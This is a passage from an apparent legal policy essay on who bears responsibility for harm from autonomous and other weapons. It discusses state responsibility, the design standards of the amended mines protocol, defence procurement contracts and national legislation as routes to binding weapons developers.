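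Separate standards may still be needed because of the second element, breach. Killing a civilian by mistake is not always a breach, because the duty is to take feasible precautions. A tribunal can decide what was feasible only by looking at what the state's people knew and could have done, which brings back much of the inquiry into individual roles. In the ferry case, where everyone did enough, there may be no breach, and the passengers would then get nothing under these rules. Crootof designed her war torts for this kind of harm. State responsibility would also have done little for the families of the Patriot's victims, since the shootdowns did not breach the duties to spare civilians.

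These rules also do not give a government a way to prevent the next accident. Besides paying compensation, a responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and may have to offer assurances that it will not happen again. Such an assurance is useful only if the state then tells a particular office to test for tractors and a particular commander to read the results. A state can pay compensation without assigning these tasks. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the USS Vincennes's Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The payment did not establish who should have given the ship's crew a display of changes in altitude.

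Claims also depend on governments. If a farmer is killed, his state may be too weak to press a claim, may be an ally of the state that killed him, or may be that state. International law does not treat individual and state responsibility as alternatives. The Rome Statute provides that its rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states, and the Commission's articles likewise leave individual responsibility untouched. State responsibility is best seen as a guarantee to outsiders that someone will be held responsible, while separate standards for each actor organise the work inside the state.

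### From a treaty to a company's workshop

A treaty duty on weapons design binds a developer only if a state imposes it through legislation, export licences or procurement contracts.

The convention under which the Geneva group works already contains an example. Its protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, has a numerical design standard for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter over a distance. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a backup that deactivates them, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. If b is the share of backups that fail, the two mechanisms fail independently and no more mines destroy themselves after the first month, then

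0.1 × b ≤ 0.001

and b can be at most 1 per cent. A defence ministry can copy those figures into a contract, and a factory can test whether it meets them.

The same protocol requires armed forces to train their personnel to match their duties. It also requires states to prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction, including through criminal penalties for those who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. The treaty's obligations on states therefore lead to separate standards for manufacturers and soldiers, and a task for legislators.

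A protocol on autonomous weapons could use this model, though the numbers would be harder to choose. A timer fails at roughly the same rate in most fields, but a classifier's error rate can vary with its surroundings. A classifier that mistakes few lorries for tanks in a desert may mistake many in a town, and the share of false alarms also depends on how many lorries there are. States could instead require testing in the conditions where an armed force plans to use the weapon, as the July draft did, and let national authorities set the tolerable error rate and publish their reasons.

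Contracts are the quickest way for states to influence companies. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) presented a report on military procurement to delegates in March 2026. Procurement matters, according to the event description on the meeting page of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, because it is when officials specify how people and the machine will interact, and when legal reviews and assurance take place. Directive 3000.09 also affects companies through procurement, since the department can refuse a weapon that does not let operators exercise judgement. But a contract can only be as strict as the buyer wants, and the Anthropic dispute arose because the company wanted stricter terms than the department did.

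Legislation is slower but applies whoever the customer is. It would also have to overcome commercial secrecy. Türkiye said in September that the Geneva report should not be read as requiring anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Commanders can do without the source code, but they need to know whether the weapon confuses ambulances with military trucks. A government that shields its manufacturers from disclosing even that leaves its own officers unable to meet their standard.
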